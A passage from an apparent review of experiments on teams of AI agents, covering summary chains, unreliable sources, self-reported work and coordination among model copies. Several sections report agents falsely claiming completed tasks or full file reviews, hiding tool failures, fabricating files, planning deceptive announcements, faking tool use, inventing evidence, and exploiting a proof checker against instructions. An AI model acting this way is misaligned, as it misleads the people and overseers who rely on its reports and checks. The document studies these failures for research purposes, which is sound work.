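In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) instead told each agent to share "the important parts" with the next. They passed a 195-word news story about library renovations through 100 instances of Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 34% of the story's 26 details survived, and the final text was about 50 words long. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. If the agents had kept losing details at the early rate, almost nothing would have remained, so the formula with a constant γ doesn't fit this kind of summary. The agents seem to settle on a short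 version containing the details they all treat as important.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) supports the view that instructions explain much of the difference. It repeats an earlier experiment in which agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase in the instructions, the message drifted from the original significantly faster.

### What happens to doubt

In the library story, hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared especially fast, with a half-life of one step, while the place name survived every time. This early loss matters more for ordinary teams than the results after 100 steps, because many teams pass a message on once or twice but few do so 100 times.

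Stated confidence doesn't always rise, though. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners that had the same content but ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their expressed certainty initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the tentative texts had become more confident and the assertive ones less so, and all were close to 4.4. A reader of the final versions would have little idea how sure the original writer was.

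Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested a way to preserve how certain a claim is when notes are compressed. He wrote 60 claims in two forms, either with a remark in brackets such as "(unconfirmed)" or with a separate labelled field for certainty. A model then had to compress each claim together with seven other notes into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt 30% of the time with the labelled field and 14% with the remark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it 56% and 41% of the time. Making the remark longer didn't help. The labelled field is an easy improvement, but the models still often dropped the doubt under such a tight word limit.

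### Handing over unfinished work

An agent in the middle of a task may not yet know which of its observations matter, which makes them harder to hand over than facts already stated in a brief or a news story. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. Each attempt at a game, which Liu calls a life, ends quickly. Someone who knows the rules can state them in 300 characters, and agents that receive such a statement nearly always win.

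In the main experiment, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, one agent played all eight lives and remembered everything. All six models did worse in the chain of eight agents. For four of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the chain learned about as much as one agent did in four lives.

Liu then changed what the agents could read. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 in the last four lives, on the ten games where its chain lost the most.

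| Arrangement | Score |
| :- | :- |
| Each note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note written from the full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| No notes, and each new agent reads the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every life, so replacing the agent caused no loss. Fitting the lessons into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous one caused the largest loss, 1.82 points, or 70% of the total. This share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. These games were chosen for their large losses, so they probably exaggerate the effect. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points in the chain and regained 0.39 (about 61%) when it wrote its notes from the full record.

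If a note stated a rule correctly, the agents carried it correctly into the next note 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only when an agent compares several lives, and by then the observations from the earlier lives are gone. The agent that had the clue couldn't recognize it as a clue, as with the supply truck in the evacuation task.

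Better instructions did little to prevent this. Scores barely changed when Liu asked the agents to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Longer notes helped more. When notes could run to 1,500 characters, the score of GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain rose from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because there was room for observations that nobody had yet explained. For teams that can store the full record, the easier solution is to let each agent read it when writing the next summary.

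## Experiments in which some reports are false

Groups in hidden-profile experiments fail mostly because agents leave facts out. A team can also fail when it has received every fact it needs, because one of the reports is false. Researchers have studied this by placing a liar among an agent's sources, changing agents' choices without telling them, and checking agents' claims about their own work.

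### The unreliable scout

Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when one of their sources lies. In each episode, one agent, the listener, makes ten to fifteen decisions about things it can't observe, such as which of two routes is faster. It depends on four scouts, which are scripts rather than language models. Each scout reports on some of the facts, and their reports overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Anthropic never tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

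Anthropic compares the listener with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted the liar.

The table uses invented numbers to show two decisions in which scout D is the liar. The scouts report speeds in km/h, and the listener should choose the faster road.

| Decision | Road | A | B | C | D | Average of all | Average without D |
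| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | North | 60 | 60 | – | 24 | 48 | 60 |
| 1 | South | 50 | – | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | East | – | – | 40 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| 2 | West | 50 | 50 | – | – | 50 | 50 |

A listener that trusts everyone takes the south road and then the east road, and is wrong both times. In the first decision, A and B both contradict D about the north road, so the second rule discards D's report and chooses correctly. In the second decision, only C and D report on the east road, and the listener can't tell which report is false unless it remembers that A and B contradicted D earlier.

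When the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models also closed more of the gap in accuracy between trusting everyone and excluding the liar. For example, if trusting everyone gave 60% accuracy and excluding the liar gave 90%, a model with 81% accuracy would have closed 70% of the gap. The models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios that Anthropic tried.

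This liar is fairly easy to catch because it works alone and lies about things that other scouts can see. A more cunning one could tell the truth until the most important decision, and two liars with the same story could even get an honest scout excluded. The test also doesn't show whether the listener recognises false reports as lies, since a scout with a broken speedometer would produce similar contradictions, but the difference hardly matters for choosing a road.

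A listener can sometimes spot a false report without knowing anything about the source's past. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes over a million trials in which six models judged sources that used made-up statistics, such as an impossibly narrow margin of error. The models reliably detected these statistics in isolation, but accepted them when they had to combine several sources. Some pointed out the problem in their reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. Anthropic similarly concluded that its own models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but tend not to act on this unless prompted.

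### A stag hunt with altered choices

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents play a stag hunt, a game in which players gain from cooperating only if enough others do too. The software secretly reversed some of the agents' choices. In the main setting, five agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If at least three choose the stag, each of them gets 4. If fewer do, they get nothing. An agent that chooses the hare always gets 2.

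The agents take turns announcing a choice, "stag" or "hare", and a one-sentence reason. If the software has marked an agent as corrupted, it switches the agent's announced choice and has the same model write a reason for the new one. Later agents see only the altered announcement, and nobody tells them that announcements can be altered. Each group ran on one of seven models and played up to four rounds.

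*Intended success* means that at least three agents originally chose the stag. *Public success* means that at least three choices are still "stag" after the software has altered them. With one corrupted agent, both rates were 97.2%. With four, intended success was still 77.8%, but public success fell to 12.3%. Most of this fall follows arithmetically from the reversals. If all five agents choose the stag and the software reverses three of the choices, only two stag hunters are left.

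The honest agents also became less cooperative, and their payoffs show roughly how much. If the original choices had counted, honest agents would have earned an average of 3.22 with three corrupted agents and 3.03 with four. An honest agent earns 2 from choosing a hare and at most 4 from choosing a stag, so to reach those averages, honest agents must have chosen the stag in at least 61% of turns with three corrupted agents and at least 52% with four.

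The honest agents actually received payoffs of 1.70 and 1.44. With four corrupted agents, the public success rate is so low that s can't be much above 52%, because more failed stag hunts would have lowered the payoff further. The honest agents would have earned 2 by always choosing the hare, so they kept trying to cooperate more often than was good for them.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the agents seemed to keep track of who was reliable. A rule that counts all announcements equally predicted 82.9% of the honest agents' choices, while one that gives more weight to agents whose earlier announcements had matched the outcome predicted 85.0%. The difference is too small to show that the agents were doing anything more than counting.

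The altered announcement misrepresents what the agent wanted to do, but it also counts as the agent's move, so listeners that believe it are correctly informed about the hunt. The experiment therefore has less to do with lying than with agents doing something other than what they intended. To measure the effect of false messages alone, researchers would have to alter the announcement and leave the move unchanged, which Liu and colleagues suggest for future work. The experiment also had no five-agent groups without corruption, so nobody knows how much the first corrupted agent reduced cooperation.

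### False reports that agents write themselves

Agents also make false reports without a script or software causing them to. An agent that says all the tests passed because it misread the results has made an error, while one that saw a test fail and says the same thing to mislead a teammate is being deceptive. Both misinform the teammate, but they may need different remedies. Researchers can't observe an agent's intentions directly, so the conclusions they can draw depend on what they compare the report with.

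| Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Report and final state of the system | The claim is false | Whether the agent had seen evidence against it |
| Report and log of the agent's actions | The claim conflicts with evidence the agent had | Whether the agent overlooked the evidence or hid it |
| Private plan, announcement and action | The agent had written down a false announcement in advance | Whether the written plan reflects what drove the choice |
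| Reports under different payoffs | False reports become more common when they pay | Whether the agent would do the same with a shared goal |

In AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, a program checks the apps' databases after the agent has finished, so the agent's report can be compared with the result. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), among systems that state explicitly when they are done, agents claimed success in 75.8% of failures. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents also reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it was not.

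Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used logs instead. They asked agents on 12 models to review a set of files and report what they had covered. All the files fit in the models' contexts, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even so, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that it had skipped files.

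Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone should look again. The rates won't hold for every kind of work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

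These agents reported to a user, but a second experiment was closer to teamwork. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, either requiring or forbidding them to use subagents. With subagents, more reviews covered every file. But in 83–100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agent didn't disclose the gap. For the Claude models, this share was higher than when one agent did all the work.

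The false claim in such a review may have started with a subagent that said it had read everything, in which case the orchestrator passed on the error in good faith. The published rates don't distinguish this case from one in which the orchestrator ignored an honest report. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

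Evidence of concealment is stronger when the agent has just received an error message. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or missing files. When an agent couldn't open the file it needed, it often answered the question anyway without mentioning the problem. GPT-4.1 did this in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. Some agents that couldn't download a file wrote one themselves and treated it as the original. But many of the tasks required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which leaves little room to report a failure. Guo and colleagues found that these formats made the behaviour much more common.

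### Announcements that agents plan to break

A log can show that an agent had evidence against its claim, but not that it planned to mislead anyone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, therefore had agents record their plans privately. Groups of five agents on the same model played ten rounds of six different games. In each round, an agent privately wrote down what it would do and what it would announce, then made its announcement, heard the others and acted. The researchers called a deception premeditated if the agent had planned a false announcement and then carried out the plan.

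How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% in Weakest Link to 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, where the players split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of the cases were premeditated. But only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's cases in the Volunteer's Dilemma were premeditated, so in most of them it changed its plan after announcing it.

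Some false announcements did no harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off than if they had all ordered the expensive one. Agents could also become more honest with experience. Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in its first round of this game and 6% in the second.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan is text the model generates and may not reflect what produced the action. Asking agents separately for an intended action and a planned announcement may also have suggested to them that the two could differ. Each player had its own payoff, so these rates don't measure how often agents would mislead a teammate with the same goal.

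Agents may also misreport in a seemingly cooperative team if they can gain from it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a chain private information and a reason to distort it. The next agent acted on the altered report, so the handoff looked successful. The cheap-talk model describes this kind of incentive, though in this experiment the sender could also invent details. Across their experiments with conflicting incentives, telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough when they still gained by breaking the rule and nothing in the environment enforced it.

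### Why more suspicion isn't enough

An agent can protect itself from liars by giving less weight to anyone who disagrees with the group. But in a hidden profile, the agent that disagrees may be the only one with the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that making agents more trusting in general therefore helps them use that fact but exposes them to liars, and making them less trusting does the reverse.

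As an invented example, suppose a team receives 100 reports that contradict what everyone else believes, and 30 of them are true. The team makes 70 mistakes if it believes them all and 30 if it ignores them all. With a check that correctly judges nine out of ten reports, whether true or false, it makes only ten. A general rule about how much to trust other agents can't achieve this because it doesn't separate the true reports from the false ones.

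The scout test and the hidden-profile tasks also differ in whether other agents can check a report. The lying scout makes claims about roads that other scouts have seen, and their reports contradict it. An agent with a private fact usually reports something that nobody else has seen, so the others have no evidence against it. A listener could therefore distrust agents that others have contradicted but still take new information seriously. A liar that knew this rule would lie only about things nobody else could see, so the listener would also need to consider how accurate each agent had been on facts that others could check.

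Better models may be able to avoid some of the trade-off. Mythos 5 was the most accurate listener in the routing test, and its groups also did best on hidden profiles. If it had just been more suspicious than the other models, we would expect its groups to have done worse on hidden profiles.

Suspicion can also lead agents to invent evidence. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which 12 agents built computer software together, a computer game, and each secretly rolled a die every day to find out whether it was a saboteur. Technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. DeepSeek then claimed to have found a hidden message in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. The other agents could have examined the same code before they voted, but they voted unanimously to exclude GPT-5, which was innocent. This is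 a single incident among agents that had been told to expect saboteurs, and DeepSeek may have believed its own accusation.

### Records, reputations and independent checks

The simplest remedy is to show teammates the evidence behind a claim. Smyth and colleagues did not have to ask an agent which files it had opened, because the software logged every tool call. An orchestrator could receive the same list of files with each subagent's report and assign an agent to read any that were not opened. The list would catch only some false claims, because in 17.8% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

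The agents also must not be able to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents' hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool use in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

When nobody can check a claim directly, the past accuracy of the agent making it can help others decide whether to believe it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains models to judge their peers from earlier interactions, and even small models learned to do this reasonably well. But a model's accuracy dropped sharply when it judged the wrong peer to be reliable. A false report can therefore do more harm when it comes from an agent with a good record.

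Agents also have to last long enough to build a reputation. Anthropic points out that today's agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. A developer could keep records for each model instead of each instance, but those records wouldn't distinguish an instance that had read the files from one that hadn't.

An independent check works best if the checker doesn't start from the report. *Under the Influence* (2026) proposes a system that handles advice in separate contexts. One query identifies the action the adviser recommends, another estimates how good the result would be, and a third chooses an action without seeing the advice. The design addresses the paper's finding that models still followed bad advice even when they could judge an action's value well enough.

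Using another language model as the checker isn't always enough. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, language models acting as judges took confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished, instead of checking the database, where the missing change would have been obvious. The team's structure may also help. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which teams with a hierarchy lost less accuracy to faulty agents than teams of peers did. That benefit presumably depends on whether the agent at the top checks what it receives.

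Agents that detect a false report also need a way to remove it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. The software automatically added every proof that passed its checker to a shared library. After the agents had proved 37 of the statements, one agent discovered a flaw in the checker. Within 27 minutes, the library contained false proofs of the other 34, although every agent's instructions forbade cheating.

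About 14% of the agents used the flaw and 62% never noticed it. The other 24% objected, and some warned their peers or filed complaints. But they had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library, and nobody was reading the complaints during the run. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the open channels that spread the false proofs also let other agents discover them. Cutting off communication would have slowed the cheating but also made it harder for honest agents to find out why the problems were disappearing.

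## Experiments with copies of one model

Most teams in the experiments so far ran on copies of one model, but few researchers tested what difference that made. Copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation. This helps when agents need to make the same choice, such as which folder to look in for a file, but hurts when they need to make different ones, such as which task to take.

Suppose two agents that can't communicate each choose room A or room B. Agents on one model choose A 80% of the time, and agents on another choose it 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). Two copies of the first model end up in the same room 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 32% for a pair with one agent from each model (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The copies therefore do better when the task is to meet, and the mixed pair does better when the task is to choose separate rooms.

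Researchers can measure such effects by comparing *self-play*, in which a model works with a copy of itself, to *cross-play*, in which it works with a different model.

### Matching without talking

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, explain focal points with a game. Two players who can't communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they choose the same one. If they choose at random, they win 1% of the time. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100, because these numbers stand out. If both players choose randomly among those three, they win a third of the time.

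The researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier study. One question lists five times in the week, from Monday morning to Saturday night. In one version, players just pick an option, while in another they earn points only if they pick the same option as a partner.

If m of n players choose an option, the chance that two randomly selected players both chose it is m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Adding this up over all options gives the chance that two players match. Aharon and colleagues multiply that chance by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table shows the average scores. The Llama column combines three versions of Llama and the Qwen column combines two of Qwen, so exact copies would probably match more often.

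| Questions and instructions | People | Llama | Qwen |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People hardly agreed when they just picked an option, but agreed much more often when they tried to match. The models agreed almost as often when they just picked as when they tried to match. Their above-chance agreement when just picking was over 80% of what it was when they tried, compared with about 15% for people. So the models seem to match mainly because they are similar, and much less because they predict what a partner would choose.

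Models from the same family matched substantially more often than a mixture of models. Aharon and colleagues write that people were better at matching on the Nottingham questions even when all the models came from one family. But in their table Llama is ahead of people, so the claim is doubtful for that model.

Models also differ from people in which options they find salient. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 or 1981, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When choosing among four American states and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while models tended to take whichever option came first. Two copies that both take the first option will match if they see the list in the same order, but probably won't if the order differs. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote a long analysis and then took the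 first option anyway.

### A signal with two meanings

In some games, players lose more by failing to match. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) includes nine games. In one of them, *Cat & Dog*, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to guess which. They both score 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and they end up with 5. Either player can also end the game for a score of 1 point or less.

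If both players take "light on" to mean a cat, they score 10 every time. They do just as well if both take it to mean a dog. But if they disagree, they always lose 10. Let p be the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice intends. Signalling then earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is better than the safe 5 only if p is above 75%. So without an agreed meaning, Alice should remove the wall unless she has good reason to think Bob will interpret the light as she does.

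Some of the agents in the study wrote a single program for both roles before the game. Hayler and colleagues call it "self-play" when such a program plays with itself, but the model wrote both halves together, so they fit each other. Pairing two programs that the same model wrote separately is a better test of how copies coordinate.

| Game | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
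| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cat & Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Card game with lettered moves | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

In Cat & Dog, copies did a little better than mixed pairs, but both did worse than they would have by removing the wall. Scores varied widely between models. Pairs of programs written separately by Gemini 3 Pro scored 10, those by GPT-5.2 scored 9.5, and those by Claude Opus 4.5 scored −7.5. These figures are rough because each comes from only three pairs. Many programs used alphabetical order to choose the signal, but they applied it differently. Some paired "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1 and so paired "cat" with "off".

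The card game also has two equally good sets of signals and a safe choice worth 8. Nearly all the programs paired the letter A with card 1 and C with card 2. Because programs written by different models agreed, copies had no advantage.

In the tunnel game, two agents start at opposite ends and lose a point per turn until they have swapped places. Only one fits through the narrow part at a time, so they have to act differently. Gemini's programs still lost fewer points with each other (5) than with other models' programs (17). They presumably all let the same player go first, which worked because each program knew which player it was. Claude's programs lost more points with each other (68) than with other models' programs (35). So copies can divide roles if they have different labels and apply the same rule to them, but some models don't do this reliably.

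Other agents wrote no program and chose each move during the game. In Cat & Dog, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points when playing with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. In a game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to signal a cat, but GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is naturally a warning and guessed a dog. Gemini had noted that the signal was arbitrary but used it anyway to avoid spending points on the wall.

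Agents coordinated worse when they were told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this information, but in only about 5% with it. In the other cases, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 acted as if all its copies shared a natural meaning for the signal, but the model had no consistent meaning for it.

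Newer models don't reliably avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time when it reasoned at length and never when it reasoned briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time.

Hayler and colleagues largely fixed play in the single-round game with a short instruction to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. Given this instruction, agents on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safe 5 in every pairing when they chose each move during the game. The smaller GPT-5 mini came close, averaging 4.5 to 4.9. But in the ten-round game, the same instruction lowered the score of Grok 4.1 Fast from 96 to 50 and that of GPT-5.2 from 83 to 50. Agents given the instruction played safe every time instead of using the early rounds to settle on a signal that could benefit them later. The instruction therefore suits agents that meet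 once better than agents that work together for longer.

### Numbers that have to add up

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which copies fail if they all do the same thing. Each agent in a group names a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group, and they can't communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

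Riedl's 2026 web page about the paper gives the example of ten agents whose numbers must add up to 55. If they all say 5, the sum is 50, and if they all then say 6, it is 60. As long as they all make the same change, the sum jumps back and forth over the target. They can hit it if five say 5 and five say 6, but they have to reach that split without agreeing on it.

In 7,150 preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. This makes sense because copies with the same prompt give almost the same answer at temperature 0.

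Riedl then ran groups of ten with three kinds of prompt. Some agents got only the rules. Others also got a persona with details such as a name, an occupation and personality traits. The rest got a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To test whether the groups were more than collections of individuals, Riedl looked for information that only several agents together provide, which he calls synergy. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose "high" or "low", and the next round goes well if they chose differently and badly otherwise. One agent's choice alone doesn't help predict how the round will go, but both choices together predict it with certainty.

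One of Riedl's measures compares the group's error with the agents' separate guesses:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. The first term measures how well the current error predicts the next one. The sum adds up how well each agent's guess on its own predicts the next error. If S is positive, the group's total carries information that the separate guesses don't.

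S falls below zero when copies all act the same way at the same time. Suppose ten agents all switch together between a high and a low guess. The group's error gives one bit of information about the next error, but each agent's guess also gives one bit, so S is 1 − 10 = −9. A group can have some synergy and still score below zero if its agents also duplicate one another, so Riedl also used measures based on pairs and groups of three.

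He compared the results with scrambled versions of the same data. One mixes up which agent made each guess, which removes any stable roles. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks its connection with the others. If synergy disappears after scrambling, it must have depended on roles or timing.

Groups showed some synergy under each of the three prompts. Personas made the agents differ from one another in stable ways. When the prompt also told agents to think about others, they kept to roles that complemented each other, and the group's behaviour became more stable. GPT-4.1, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed strong synergy with this prompt, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama mostly didn't.

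Yet success rates were similar with all three prompts. Riedl reports that groups did better when they combined a common direction with complementary roles, but this comparison between groups doesn't show that the prompts helped them win. The measure may be useful for finding out how a group works, but whether the group succeeds has to be checked separately. Riedl also doesn't claim that a team is better at this task than one agent. A single agent that controlled the whole sum could find any target from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time.

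### A memory store that agents didn't know they shared

In the games so far, agents know that they have partners. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested agents that don't know this. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save notes, which the prompt described as part of each agent's own workspace.

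Two of the agents needed each other's results. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the second had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Each had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but was given only its own six-digit number. The other two agents could solve their tasks alone.

The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra. They first listed the notes and found none. Each agent in the pair then saved its own half under the name its task used, "C_A" or "C_B". When they listed the notes again, they found the missing half, read it and gave the right answer. The prompt hadn't mentioned other agents, and the notes didn't show who had written them.

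To check that the shared notes made this possible, the researchers gave each agent a private store and left the tools and instructions unchanged. With the shared store, both agents in the pair were right in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, they were never both right. The researchers also tried removing the store, but that is a weaker control because it also changes the prompt and the available actions.

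An ordinary instruction in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting", made almost as much difference. Without it, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's note fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not check it again after their partner had written something. An agent may therefore miss useful information because it checked too early, much like the personal assistants that ordered before reading their messages.

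Some of the nine models in the main experiment always saved their half and others never did, and the more advanced models weren't consistently better at this. When agents could see another agent's note, they read it in 493 of 501 runs.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the original code or results. Both researchers recorded digital fingerprints of their designs, data and analyses before exchanging results, with some listed exceptions. The general pattern was the same in both versions, and removing the instruction to check again had an identical effect. But one model's rate was 28 percentage points lower in the rebuilt version, and another result couldn't be estimated. Small technical choices, such as how strictly the software checks the format of an agent's reply, changed a model's measured behaviour. The two researchers belong to the same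 group, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

An agent may also read another agent's note without meaning to cooperate. In the GPT-6 Astra run, the two agents with separate tasks both saved a result as "eighth_term", and the second note replaced the first. One agent then found 77 where it had saved 52, decided that the stored value was wrong and submitted 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues count this accident as a read across agents. Choosing the same name helped neither agent here. The names that helped the pair came from the task, so agents running on different models might have found each other's notes just as easily.

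### When everyone makes the same choice

The choice of "eighth_term" resembles a result from Anthropic's game-building experiment, in which 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. By the matching formula, two randomly selected agents had the same name at least 35% of the time. That rate would have been excellent for agents trying to find each other, but these agents each needed a separate branch, so the shared name caused a conflict.

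Copies of one model also produce less varied work. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, a swarm could build anything impressive, and over half of the agents chose either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

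In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any one round by defecting, but everyone gets a lower reward if all defect than if all cooperate. Anthropic's agents could talk, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Their similarity explains why they made the same choice, but not why that choice was to defect. If copies always choose alike, they can only all cooperate or all defect, so an agent that recognised this would have a good reason to cooperate.

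The job queue experiment shows how a tactic that might help one agent can become useless when all of them use it. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

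None of these tests compared copies of one model with a mixture of models. A mixture might also have flooded the queue, since each agent had a reason to ask often. The branch names are clearer evidence of similarity, because the agents could have chosen almost any name and had nothing to gain from picking the same one. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. Similar choices can also benefit the agents at someone else's expense, as when sellers' agents settle on the same price.

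Adding randomness is a poor way to make copies divide up work. If four agents each choose one of four jobs at random, they cover all four only 9% of the time (4!/4⁴), though they never do if they all make the same choice. If each agent instead has a different number from 1 to 4 and takes the job with that number, they cover all four every time. Being copies may help, because they are likely to interpret the rule the same way. Because every copy has the same weights, the user, an orchestrator or the software has to assign the numbers. Agents can also claim jobs one at a time, as they did in Anthropic's compiler experiment.

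## Experiments with one principal and with several

Copies of one model share habits but may work for different people. A shared principal gives agents one set of goals, one authority over all their work and someone who can settle their disputes. A shared model or developer mainly affects agents' tendencies, such as how readily they act, give way or take over. Few experiments vary only one of these factors, so the results depend on what the researchers kept the same.

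### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that serves all users with a team in which each user has an agent. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments, where the users can't all get everything they want:

- Computing budget: 4 to 16 researchers run jobs overnight on a shared token budget that is too small for all of them.
- Merge queue: four users each want a change added to a program before a release, but there isn't enough machine time to test every change.
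- Clinic: urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook that patient.
- Personal assistants: 4 to 16 users order food or book a restaurant or trip together, and one of them has a particular request.

All the agents in a team ran on the same model and could exchange messages.

| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
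| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of changes added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
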